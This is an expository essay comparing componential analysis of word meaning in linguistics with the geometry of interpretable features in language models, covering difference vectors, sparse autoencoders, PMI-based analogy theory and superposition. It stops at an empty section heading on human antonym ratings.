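# Do the interpretable features of language models have binary contrastive structure?

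## What binary contrastive structure means, in word meanings and in vectors

Componential analysis describes the meaning of a word as a set of smaller components, many of which come in opposed pairs. *Man* is [+male] and [+adult], *girl* is [−male] and [−adult], and other combinations of the same few components describe related words. Linguists and anthropologists developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, and it had serious critics almost from the start.

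Language models appear to contain something very similar. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers before it predicts the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such models, have since found patterns in those numbers that correspond to meanings people can name, such as gender, sentiment or tense. Do these patterns work like the linguist's components, which each have two opposed values and combine freely? The answer depends largely on how we interpret the question, and the linguists' debate is a useful guide because it raised most of the same difficulties decades earlier.

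### Componential analysis

In the broadest sense, according to Goddard, in *Componential analysis*, the term covers any attempt to formalise and standardise the analysis of word meanings. The classic form is a grid of signs:

| | male | adult |
|---|---|---|
| man | + | + |
| woman | − | + |
| boy | + | − |
| girl | − | − |
| child | ± | − |

Every word in the grid is also [+human]. The ± beside *child* means that the word does not specify sex. Two components with two values each yield four combinations, and ten would yield 1,024, so a small stock of components could in principle distinguish the words of a large vocabulary. The components would also explain why some sentences sound wrong. Allan's *A history of semantics* gives the example *My brother is pregnant*, in which *pregnant* conflicts with the [+male] in *brother*.

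The idea of binary contrast came from the study of speech sounds. In the 1930s Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, linguists of the Prague school, used oppositions between phonemes (sounds that can distinguish one word from another) to break each phoneme into properties such as voicing and nasality. Trubetzkoy regarded opposition as a notion of logic that wasn't specific to sounds, as Dresher recounts in *Contrast in Phonology 1867–1967*. At first they sorted oppositions into "correlations", which are binary and recur in more than one pair of phonemes, and "disjunctions", which covered all the others. According to *Some Notes on Trubetzkoy’s Abandonment of Disjunctive Oppositions*, Trubetzkoy gave up the disjunction in 1936 because it was too crude for the languages he had studied. Voicing is a correlation in English because it distinguishes /b/ from /p/ and also /d/ from /t/. Similarly,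 *man* seems to differ from *woman* in the same way that *boy* differs from *girl*.

Jakobson applied features to the grammatical cases of Russian in 1936. In 1956 the anthropologists Floyd Lounsbury and Ward Goodenough extended the method to kinship terms, each in a paper in the journal *Language*. Lounsbury began with Spanish, where a suffix marks the sex of the relative (*tío* and *tía*, *hijo* and *hija*). English *uncle* and *aunt* have no such suffix, but sex is just as much a part of their meaning.

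Goodenough's later encyclopedia article, *Componential Analysis*, shows how an analyst checks a component. An English *uncle* is male, two genealogical steps away, not a lineal relative, and of a senior generation, and any connection by marriage is in that senior generation. Changing any one of these attributes requires a different word. A different sex gives *aunt*, a different distance *great-uncle*, a lineal relation *grandfather*, a junior generation *nephew*, and a marriage in one's own generation *wife's uncle*. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they build contrast pairs, which are two words or texts that differ, as far as possible, in only one property.

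Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor brought components into generative grammar in 1963, calling them "semantic markers", and Katz later analysed *bachelor* as human, adult, male and single. Algirdas Greimas's *Sémantique structurale* (1966) and Eugene Nida's *Componential Analysis of Meaning* (1975) treated the approach at book length. Greimas set opposed terms on a shared "semantic axis".

Even kinship, which shows the method at its best, is less tidy than the grid above. Goodenough distinguishes a paradigm, in which every variable applies to every term, from a taxonomy, in which some variables only subdivide what others have already marked off. The kinship systems that anthropologists had analysed mixed the two. For the twelve terms used on Moala, an island in Fiji, Goodenough needs five variables. Only one of them, distance in generations, applies to all twelve terms, and it has three values.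 The language he chose to illustrate the method therefore lacks both full crossing and a uniform two-way split.

### Privative, equipollent and gradual oppositions

Trubetzkoy's later classification of oppositions is more useful than the early one. In a privative opposition, one member has a property that the other lacks, as /b/ has voicing and /p/ does not. In a gradual opposition, two or more members have different degrees of the same property, as vowels differ in how far the mouth opens. The course handout *Week 2* defines an equipollent opposition as one that is neither privative nor gradual. Each member has a positive property of its own, as /p/ uses the lips and /t/ uses the tip of the tongue.

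Word meanings show all of these patterns. *Married* and *unmarried* look privative. *Hot* and *cold* are gradual. *Sense Relations* (Cann, 2011) describes such gradable opposites as contraries on a scale that depends on the thing under discussion, since a man who is tall for a human is not tall for a building. Contraries cannot both be true of a thing, but both can be false. Lukewarm water, for example, is neither hot nor cold. The notation [−male] suggests that *male* and *female* form a privative opposition, with women as humans who lack something, but most people would call the opposition equipollent. Plus and minus signs record all of these cases in the same way, so they don't show which kind of opposition is meant, and vectors have the same ambiguity.

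Jakobson, the leading advocate of two-valued features, also used four marks in a 1949 analysis of French with John Lotz: plus, minus, ± for an intermediate value, and a blank where a feature was not needed to tell a phoneme from the rest. They marked the consonants /l/ and /r/ as ± for "vocality", placing them between the vowels and the other consonants, and left their nasality blank.

French also shows that more than one set of features can describe the same contrasts. Its stops (/p/, /t/, /k/) and its fricatives (/f/, /s/, /ʃ/) never share an exact place of articulation. An analyst can therefore distinguish them all by exact place alone, or by broader categories of place together with whether the airflow stops. Trubetzkoy preferred the first analysis and Jakobson and Lotz the second, and Dresher concludes that logic alone cannot decide between them. Likewise, axes that neatly separate all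 the items in a language model may be the analyst's choice among several sets that would work equally well.

### Objections and replies

Katz and Fodor divided the meaning of a word into markers, which recur across the vocabulary, and a "distinguisher", which holds whatever is left over. Dwight Bolinger objected in 1965 that one can always break the distinguisher down into further markers, with no natural place to stop. Allan, who cites Bolinger, considers the first version of the theory fatally flawed and counts at least five differently structured analyses of the verb *chase* in Katz's own publications. Katz's failure to settle on one analysis makes it hard to believe that the components are simply there to find.

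Even the examples that seemed safest have problems. John Lyons, like several linguists before and after him, suggested a grid in which *bull*, *cow* and *calf* contrast with *stallion*, *mare* and *foal*, so that *bull* is bovine, male and adult. But Allan points out that English speakers also talk of bull calves, which aren't adult, and of bull elephants, whales and alligators, which aren't bovine. That reduces the meaning of *bull* to "male, and probably bovine". Lyons later resisted treating all opposites alike. Cann notes that he reserved the word *antonymy* for gradable pairs, which puts *hot* and *cold* in a different class from *male* and *female*.

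Fodor then turned against the programme he had helped to start. In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) reviewed the roles that definitions were supposed to play in theories of reference, inference, sentence comprehension and concept learning, and concluded that accounts without definitions did better in each. Part of their case was experimental. If *kill* means "cause to die", and people unpack that definition whenever they understand the word, then sentences with such causative verbs should show a measurable effect of the extra complexity. Fodor and colleagues reported no such effect.

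Their argument about *blue* matters more here. Whatever is blue is coloured. If components explained this, *blue* would mean "coloured and F" for some further component F, but the only candidate for F is blueness itself. Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, replies largely by loosening the theory. He argues that a word such as *blue* can have internal structure without having a definition. The structure is also not always a flat list of conjoined properties. A polygon is a closed rectilinear plane figure, but only plane figures can be rectilinear, so "plane figure" sits above "rectilinear" in the structure. This seems a good defence of decomposition, but it is a problem for anybody who hopes for components that combine freely, because "rectilinear" now needs another component in order to apply.

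Prototype theory challenged the use of plus and minus values to define word meanings. Componential analysis treats a meaning as a checklist, but a one-legged owl or a plucked chicken fails the obvious checklist for *bird* and is still a bird. Psychologists such as Eleanor Rosch found that people grade members of a category as better and worse examples. In George Lakoff's reading of one such set of rankings, a carrot belongs to the vegetables to degree 1.0, a tomato to degree 0.68 and a pickle to degree 0.006. This is evidence against dimensions with only two positions, but not against dimensions in general, since a tomato and a carrot can both have positions along a scale. According to Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, Fodor later rejected prototypes as well as definitions because both make having one concept depend on having others.

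The narrower claim that some kinds of words decompose has held up better. Ray Jackendoff, a linguist who decomposes verbs at length, thinks that among nouns only kinship terms and geometric figures decompose satisfactorily. *Man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* are similar to kinship terms, so results from language model experiments that rely on them may not hold for other nouns.

### Hidden states, directions and sparse autoencoders

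A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the hidden state. A hidden state is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number. Single axes rarely have a recognisable meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are lines through the space along which a state can lie further one way or the other. The two ends of a direction are called its poles.

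Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models represent features as directions and that a hidden state is roughly the sum of its features' contributions. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that people can name. A famous example is word-vector arithmetic, in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. The hypothesis doesn't require both ends of a direction to carry a meaning. For example, the far end of a direction for "this text is in French" may represent only the absence of French rather than a contrary property.

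Two common ways to find a direction have opposite biases, with difference vectors favoring binary contrasts and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually favoring one-sided features. A difference vector is the mean hidden state of one group of texts minus the mean of another, or the mean of the differences within contrast pairs. Researchers choose both groups beforehand, so the result always has two labelled ends. An SAE needs no groups. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. Each latent has its own direction and an activation, a number for how strongly it contributes to that hidden state. In the ordinary design the activation is never negative, so a latent can only add its direction or contribute nothing. Such an SAE needs two latents to describe male and female, however the hidden states are arranged,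 unless it treats one of them as the default. Some newer designs allow signed latents, whose activations can be negative.

So researchers studying the same model will report two-ended features if they compute difference vectors and one-ended features if they train an ordinary SAE.

### The claim as an equation

The vector version of the componential grid is

x = b + Σ aₖvₖ, with each aₖ equal to +1 or −1.

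Here x is the hidden state for some item, b is a fixed starting point, vₖ is the direction for feature k, and aₖ is the sign from the grid. With v₁ for male and v₂ for adult, and with b at the average of the four words:

- man = b + v₁ + v₂
- woman = b − v₁ + v₂
- boy = b + v₁ − v₂
- girl = b − v₁ − v₂

*Man* minus *woman* is 2v₁, and so is *boy* minus *girl*. The four words therefore form a parallelogram, which is the geometric version of what the Prague school called a correlation.

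The equation bundles together several claims that can fail separately.

- There is one dimension per feature. The difference between male and female lies along a single line, the same line for *uncle* and *aunt* as for *boy* and *girl*.
- The two poles have contrary meanings. Going backwards along v₁ leads to "female", which is a meaning in its own right, and not just to "no information about maleness".
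- There are two values only. Items gather at two points along the line and do not spread out between them or beyond them.
- The features combine independently, a property known as factorisation. Switching one sign leaves the contributions of all the other features as they were.

*Hot* and *cold* could meet every condition here except the restriction to two values. The feature "in French" could have two values and be independent of the other features, but have no opposite pole. The generations in Moala kinship might lie along one line but still require three positions.

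Independence has an exact form. Allow a correction vector w that depends on the combination of the two signs:

x = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₁a₂w.

Any four vectors fit this equation, because it has four unknown vectors. Now *man* minus *woman* is 2(v₁ + w), *boy* minus *girl* is 2(v₁ − w), and w equals (*man* − *woman* − *boy* + *girl*)/4. The factorisation claim is that w is zero, or small compared with v₁ and v₂. The claim is much stronger when there are more features. Ten independent features have 1,024 combinations, and the equation has to fit the vectors for all of them using only eleven vectors, the ten directions and b.

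The equation also shows when a difference vector includes more than the intended feature. Subtracting the mean of all items with aₖ = −1 from the mean of all items with aₖ = +1 gives 2vₖ plus a contribution from every other feature whose average differs between the two groups. If the male words in a sample are mostly *man* and *king* and the female words mostly *girl* and *daughter*, the "gender direction" will contain a good deal of age. Contrast pairs are meant to cancel these contributions, but some properties can't be varied separately. The phonetician Henry Sweet faced this problem in 1877 with *bait* and *bet*, whose vowels differ in length, in tenseness and in the glide at the end. Dresher observes that no recombination of the three gives another English word, and Sweet had to pick one of them as the difference that counts.

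### Why two groups of items cannot settle it

Suppose that a feature is privative, so that the natural code is 1 for present and 0 for absent. Write z for this code. The signed code is then a = 2z − 1, and for a single feature

b + av = b + (2z − 1)v = (b − v) + z(2v).

If the new starting point is b − v and the new direction is 2v, the formula gives b − v at z = 0 and b + v at z = 1, the same two points that a = −1 and a = +1 gave before. With many features, the new starting point is b minus the sum of the vₖ, and every direction doubles. "Male or female" and "male or not" therefore describe the same two points, so no measurement on those points can distinguish the two descriptions.

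Any two groups with different means can also be treated as the poles. If b is the midpoint between the means and v is half the difference, the equation fits both means exactly. This works for unrelated groups, such as Tuesdays and cheese, as well as for men and women. A clean line between two groups is therefore no evidence of an opposed dimension, which here means one direction whose two poles stand for contrary meanings, with neutral items between them. The line is equally compatible with a one-sided feature, which is present to some degree or absent and has no contrary at the other end.

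Items that belong to neither group are what can separate the two. Measure the position of every item along the line from the female mean to the male mean, with −1 at the female end and +1 at the male end:

| What the model has | Male words | Female words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| one opposed dimension | +1 | −1 | 0, on the line |
| a one-sided feature for male only | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| a one-sided feature for female only | +1 | −1 | +1 |
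| two equally strong one-sided features in different directions | +1 | −1 | 0, but off the line |

The last row is easy to misread, because a position of 0 is necessary for an opposed dimension but not sufficient. If the neutral words are at c, the male words at c + m and the female words at c + f, where m and f are vectors of equal length, then the neutral words fall exactly halfway along the line whatever the angle between m and f. One therefore also has to compare the directions of m and f, using the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is −1, they are antipodal, meaning that they point in exactly opposite directions, as an opposed dimension requires. If it is 0, they are perpendicular, and male and female are two separate features that happen to exclude each other.

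The choice of neutral items also matters. Neither *person* nor *table* is male or female, but *person* leaves sex open, whereas sex does not apply to tables. Linguists can leave the value for *table* blank, as in a treatment Allan describes where sex is a function defined only for people. But the hidden state for *table* has a position along the male–female line because every hidden state does, and that position may mean nothing.

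Measuring from an item to which a contrast doesn't apply can also mislead. Suppose a model has one opposed dimension v for sex, and a direction p for being human, perpendicular to v. Relative to *table*, the male words lie at p + v and the female words at p − v, because both groups are human and a table is not. The cosine between those two vectors is (|p|² − |v|²)/(|p|² + |v|²), which is 0.6 if p is twice as long as v. A perfectly opposed dimension would then look like two features pointing in broadly the same direction. Relative to *person*, which shares p with both groups, the two vectors are v and −v, and their cosine is −1.

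The better neutral items therefore match the two groups in everything except the feature at issue, but they are not easy to find. The dictionary definition of *nurse* does not specify sex, but a model learns from what people write about nurses and may well place the word some way towards the female pole.

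## Theory: why text statistics could produce opposed dimensions

Word-vector arithmetic is older than chatbots, and the clearest theory of it concerns much simpler programs. Word2vec and GloVe, which date from 2013 and 2014, give each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, its embedding, whatever sentence the word appears in. Nobody tells these programs anything about gender or royalty. They learn only from which words occur near which others. Yet Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the embeddings satisfy

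king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The four words therefore form a parallelogram, and the interaction vector w from the previous section is close to zero. Explaining why word counts yield parallelograms would also explain why each contrast in the componential grid has one line and why contrasts combine freely. It might not explain why the two ends of each line have contrary meanings.

### From word counts to vectors

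The starting point is a count of how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Common words appear near everything, so theorists compare the count with chance:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

M is the probability of finding words i and j together, P(i, j), divided by what that probability would be if the words occurred independently, P(i)P(j). An M of 1 means no association. If M is 8 for *king* and *crown*, they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm of M is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. PMI is 0 when there is no association, and pairs that occur twice as often as chance predicts are as far above 0 as pairs that occur half as often are below it.

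Word2vec learns something close to a compressed version of this table without computing the table itself. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the usual version of word2vec reaches its optimum when the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) equals the PMI of the two words minus a constant. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) builds on this result.

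The parallelogram then comes down to a condition on the text. For every context word c,

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ≈ P(c | man) / P(c | woman),

where P(c | king) is the probability of finding c near *king*. If *beard* is thirty times as likely near *man* as near *woman*, it should also be thirty times as likely near *king* as near *queen*. Several earlier theorists simply postulated this. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive it from an assumption about what words are.

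### Words as corners of a hypercube

The assumption is an almost pure form of componential analysis. Each word is a list of d attributes, each either +1 or −1. Korchinski and colleagues give the examples of feminine or masculine, royal or non-royal, and adjective or noun. With two attributes, the possible words are the corners of a square, with three the corners of a cube, and with d the 2ᵈ corners of a hypercube. At first, every corner has a word.

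Each attribute also affects a word's company independently of the others. M(i, j) is therefore a product of d factors, one for each attribute, and each factor comes from a 2×2 table. If the two values of an attribute are equally common, the table is:

| | other word is + | other word is − |
|---|---|---|
| word is + | 1 + s | 1 − s |
| word is − | 1 − s | 1 + s |

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. At s = 0, the attribute has no influence on which words occur together. At s = 0.5, two words that agree on the attribute occur together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree occur together half as often. Each entry in the table is 1 + s·ab, where a and b are the signs of the two words.

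The next step is to find a vector of K coordinates for each word so that the dot products between the vectors reproduce M as closely as possible. The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by M only rescales. The scale factor is its eigenvalue, and an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue accounts for a large part of the table. The K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues each supply one coordinate for every word.

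Because M is a Kronecker product of 2×2 tables, one for each attribute, its eigenvectors are products of the eigenvectors of those tables. Each 2×2 table has the eigenvector (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, which is the same for both values of the attribute, and the eigenvector (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2s, which has opposite signs for the two values. Choosing one of these two for every attribute and multiplying them gives all the eigenvectors of M, and the eigenvalue of each is the product of the chosen eigenvalues.

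Choosing "ignore" for every attribute gives an eigenvector with the same value for every word. Reading a single attribute gives a column of the componential grid. Reading only gender, for example, gives +1 for every masculine word and −1 for every feminine word. Reading two attributes gives the product of their signs, which is +1 where the signs agree and −1 where they differ. With eight attributes there are 256 eigenvectors, of which 1 is constant, 8 come from single attributes, 28 are products of two, and 219 are products of three or more.

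### Gender and royalty, worked through

Take two balanced attributes, gender with s = 0.5 and royalty with s = 0.2. *Man* and *king* agree on gender and differ on royalty, so their entry in M is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The whole table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| woman | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| king | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| queen | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

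Write g and r for the gender and royalty signs of one word, and g′ and r′ for those of the other. Multiplying out the two factors gives

M = (1 + 0.5gg′)(1 + 0.2rr′) = 1 + 0.5gg′ + 0.2rr′ + 0.1(gr)(g′r′).

Each of the four terms corresponds to an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is four times the term's coefficient, because there are four words. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is plus or minus half the square root of the eigenvalue.

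| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue | Size of coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | + | + | + | + | 4 | 1.00 |
| gender | + | − | + | − | 2 | 0.71 |
| royalty | − | − | + | + | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| gender × royalty | − | + | + | − | 0.4 | 0.32 |

With two coordinates, *king* and *man* have the same vector, as do *queen* and *woman*, because these coordinates distinguish the words only by gender. With three coordinates, *king* − *man* + *woman* is (1, −0.71, 0.45), the vector for *queen*.

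The analogy fails when the fourth coordinate is included. The last coordinate of *king* − *man* + *woman* is 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.32 ≈ 0.95, while that of *queen* is −0.32. The result is 1.26 from *queen* and only 1.10 from *woman*, so *queen* is no longer the nearest word. The four-coordinate vectors reproduce M perfectly but are worse at analogies than the three-coordinate vectors.

This last coordinate is the interaction vector w from the previous section. Its length is 0.32, compared with 0.71 for gender and 0.45 for royalty, so it is not negligible. The interaction appears only because the influences of gender and royalty multiply, as the model contains no special connection between them.

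Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log M = log(1 + 0.5gg′) + log(1 + 0.2rr′) ≈ −0.16 + 0.55gg′ + 0.20rr′.

The gr term is gone, and the fourth eigenvalue is zero. The constant is now negative, but it is the same for every word, so it cancels in any difference. The analogy holds exactly, no matter how many coordinates we keep.

Korchinski and colleagues prove the general version. With d attributes, the PMI table has at most d + 1 non-zero eigenvalues, and analogies are exact whatever the strengths of the attributes. This remains true even if one value of an attribute is much rarer than the other, as with royalty. Vectors built from M itself give near-perfect analogies only if the strengths are small and similar and K is at most d + 1. Otherwise the product of two strong attributes can outrank a single weak one. For example, the product of attributes with strengths 0.9 and 0.8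 has strength 0.72, so it would enter the vectors before an attribute of strength 0.3. In simulations with eight attributes of varied strengths, the PMI vectors solved every analogy when they had at least eight coordinates, while the M vectors got worse as the number of coordinates increased.

### Tests on Wikipedia, noise and missing words

Korchinski and colleagues then built vectors from Wikipedia counts for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and tested them on Mikolov's benchmark of 19,544 analogy questions. They added a small constant to M before taking the logarithm, because many pairs of words never occur together and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The vectors from the logarithm were more accurate than those from M, as the theory predicts, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of coordinates grew.

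This is good evidence for parallelograms but much weaker evidence for opposed dimensions. The benchmark includes questions such as *hand* is to *hands* as *rat* is to *rats*, and others that pair an adjective with its superlative or a country with its nationality. Few people would call *France* and *French* opposites. The theory succeeds on such pairs too, which suggests that it describes any difference that recurs across the vocabulary, such as the one between male and female.

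The structure is also robust to noise and missing words. Random noise in the PMI table has little effect when the vocabulary is large, because the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of the noise grow only with its square root. Analogies break down only when K is large enough to include many eigenvectors that consist of noise. In a simulation with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues randomly deleted 85 per cent of the 4,096 possible words, which removes more than 97 per cent of the table, and also added some noise. Analogies still worked very well with twelve or more coordinates.

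More surprisingly, other researchers had found in 2020 that the male–female analogy survives even if one removes every co-occurrence of *king* with *queen*, *man* with *woman*, and so on. Korchinski and colleagues did this with each analogy family on Wikipedia and found only a minimal loss of accuracy. In the model, *king* differs from *queen* in how each occurs with all the other words, so removing their co-occurrence with each other changes only one number in a very long row.

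The gaps in a real vocabulary are systematic, which makes them more disruptive than random deletion. Sex applies to people and animals but not to tables, so whole regions of the hypercube are empty. In the model, such gaps would leave the PMI parallelograms intact, because every word's vector is still the same combination of its signs. But they would make attributes correlate, and the eigenvectors would then mix them. If most royal words were male, for instance, an axis could represent both gender and royalty.

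### What the hypercube model assumes

Two of the claims in question are assumptions of the model. Attributes have two values because each sign is +1 or −1, and they are independent because M is a product. Korchinski and colleagues prove that if attributes independently influence which words a word appears with, then the vectors factorise, provided that one takes logarithms. The proof isn't trivial, as the worked example shows, but neither it nor the analogy scores establish that English words really have such attributes.

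The logarithm removes only the interaction that multiplication creates. If writers use *queen* in contexts that neither its gender nor its royalty predicts, such as chess, beehives and rock music, the ratio condition fails and some of w remains. A later section describes an interaction of this kind, measured in the hidden states of language models, between whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation.

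The model doesn't imply contrary meanings either. It treats "royal or non-royal" the same way as "feminine or masculine", and recoding every attribute as present or absent, as in the previous section, would leave the parallelograms unchanged.

An appendix to the paper adds a third value, 0, for words that don't express an attribute. The male–female eigenvector remains, with neutral words at 0 on it, but a further eigenvector separates the neutral words from the words at both poles. This interferes with the test of whether the vectors from neutral words to the two poles have a cosine of −1. For vectors built from M for this attribute alone, with s = 0.5, the cosine is −0.83 if neutral words occur near male and female words at 99 per cent of the chance rate, and −0.05 if they do so at 90 per cent. An attribute that is opposed by construction can therefore look like two perpendicular features,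 even when neutral words occur near male and female words only slightly less often than chance.

### Parallelograms without binary attributes

Allen and Hospedales had already explained the analogies using the idea of paraphrase, without any attributes, binary or otherwise. A word paraphrases a set of words if its neighbours are distributed like those found where all the words in the set occur together. For example, *king* roughly paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*}. They prove that the PMI values of *king* then equal those of *man* plus those of *royal*, plus error terms. One error term measures how good the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far *man* and *royal* depend on each other statistically.

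The royal analogy holds, on this account, if {*man*, *queen*} paraphrases {*king*, *woman*}. The vectors then satisfy

queen = king − man + woman + errors.

Here each side has two words, so the errors from statistical dependence can cancel if the two pairs are similarly dependent. When Allen and Hospedales computed the errors on a small corpus, the total was smallest for *queen*, as expected. This total is four times the interaction vector w, apart from its sign. Their theorem therefore describes when gender and royalty will combine freely, using quantities that can be estimated from text.

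None of this requires opposed poles. *Royal* can be added to *man* without any property of being non-royal. Subtraction doesn't require such a property either, because Allen and Hospedales define subtracting a word as adding it to the other side of the paraphrase. One-sided features that add up will therefore produce the parallelogram just as well as opposed dimensions, so citing *king* and *queen* as evidence for [+male] and [−male] requires a further argument.

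This account is more general, but unlike the hypercube model, it offers no reason why English should contain the paraphrase. Matching vectors also don't guarantee a paraphrase, since large errors may happen to cancel or may disappear when the program compresses the PMI table into fewer dimensions.

It is also unclear how far either account extends to modern language models, which use attention, a mechanism that weighs the other words in a text differently each time. Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, adapted the paraphrase argument to attention of the kind in BERT, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. They found that deriving linear analogies can require much stronger assumptions for attention than for the older programs. The theorems about word2vec therefore don't prove that parallelograms in a large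 model's hidden states have the same origin as those in word2vec, though they may well.

### Sign patterns in next-token prediction

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) study next-token prediction, the task that language models train on (a token is a word or a piece of a word). They use a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Under strong assumptions, the model's vectors for tokens and contexts come to reflect the singular value decomposition of the centered table, which breaks it into components much as eigenvectors break up M.

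The assumptions are that training runs to its limit, that the network can assign any vector to each context, and that vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens. In real models, vectors have far fewer coordinates than that.

Each token has a positive or negative value on each component. Zhao and Thrampoulidis interpret a positive value as association with a concept, a negative value as opposition to it, and a value near zero as neutrality. However, the subtraction produces negative values whether or not the concept has an opposite. It makes the columns average zero, so the values on each component must also add up to zero, and some must be negative. A component that picked out words about cheese would give small negative values to most of the rest of the vocabulary, even though those words don't express a contrary of cheese.

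Their small demonstration uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The first component separates plants from animals. The second separates mammals from other animals, and it separates the animal context "stays warm-blooded" from "lives in water". Among plant contexts, the same component separates "grows roots" from "reproduces with pollen". The meaning of the second component's sign therefore depends on the sign of the first, which factorisation rules out.

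On more natural text, single components mostly had no recognisable meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from each of two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. They grouped the words by their signs on the five to seven strongest components, which allow 32 to 128 patterns of signs. Some patterns matched recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They also found meaningful groups this way in the word vectors of GPT-2 (2019).

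A pattern of this kind works more like a barcode than like a componential analysis such as [+male, +adult], in which each sign has its own meaning. If past-tense verbs have the pattern + − + + −, there may be no single sign that means "past". The signs may not even matter. The researchers judged the groups by their most typical words. K-means clustering, which groups points by distance and ignores signs, also recovered past-tense verbs and proper names from the same few components.

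In this model, people can usually interpret only combinations of eigenvectors, whereas in the hypercube model each leading eigenvector of the PMI table corresponds to one attribute. Correlated attributes may explain the difference, since they would mix the eigenvectors in the hypercube model too. Co-occurrence statistics can also produce curved arrangements with no poles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces these to symmetries in the statistics, and a later section discusses them.

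### Opposite directions that save room

Two features can also end up in opposite directions because a network has fewer dimensions than features to store. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of made-up features and then reconstruct it. Each feature is a number that is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get a shorter vector, multiplies that vector by the transpose of W, adds a constant for each feature, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Superposition is their name for storing more features than there are dimensions.

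A network with a single dimension for two features could store one and discard the other, or it could use W = [1, −1], which puts the first feature on the positive side and the second on the negative side. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the stored number is 1. The readout is 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −1 into the correct answer, 0. The same works in reverse for the second feature. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel and the network stores 0. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are active in one case in 400.

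In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the networks tended to arrange features in antipodal pairs of this kind over a wide range of sparsity (how often the features are 0). Other settings gave triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues also tried features that depend on each other. When only one member of a pair could be active at a time, the networks placed the two in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together went in perpendicular directions if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't.

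This makes it hard to infer opposed meaning from opposed geometry. The toy features have no meanings, so they can't be contraries, yet they pass the test with neutral items. An input with neither feature is stored at 0, exactly halfway along the line, and the cosine between the two directions is −1. Contrary properties tend to exclude each other, so a network short of dimensions would probably store male and female this way. But it could also save space by making chess moves and French verbs antipodal, since a token can't be both, and only the meanings of the two ends would distinguish that pair from male and female.

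Antipodal storage can also lead researchers to overcount the features their tools have found. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders trained on a toy model in which two pairs of features were almost perfectly antipodal, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. In each pair, a single latent was the closest match to both features. It was active every time the first feature appeared but never when the second did, because it pointed in nearly the opposite direction from the second. A score that ignored the sign of the match would count both features as found, even though the latent detected only one.

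It is unclear how common such pairs are in real models. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes were probably partly a peculiarity of their toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since proved why features in these models settle into regular arrangements, assuming the network uses all its capacity. But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a different training objective favours one large block of overlapping features instead of the small shapes that the ReLU model forms.

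The results also change when the data is more realistic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on passages from Wikipedia, using the presence or absence of each of 10,000 words as a feature. When two words often occur together, such as *December* and *Christmas*, the network can use one to help reconstruct the other, so overlap between their directions is useful. Related words therefore formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. In such a network, *hot* and *cold* would probably lie fairly close together, because writers often use both in one passage, even though the same thing can't be both at once.

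The number of dimensions available to the network also matters. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve features whose correlations ran in a cycle. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in antipodal pairs when it had between six and ten, and in perpendicular directions when it had twelve. The correlations were the same throughout, so the antipodal pairs can't have been a direct copy of oppositions in the data.

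Retraining a network might help identify accidental pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten training runs in each of several settings. The angles between particular features had a correlation of only about 0.17 from run to run when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated with one another. If two features are antipodal in one run and unrelated in the next, their opposition is probably just a way of saving space. If they are antipodal in every run, something in the data is responsible, though it may be only that the two never occur together.

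## Comparisons with human ratings on antonym scales

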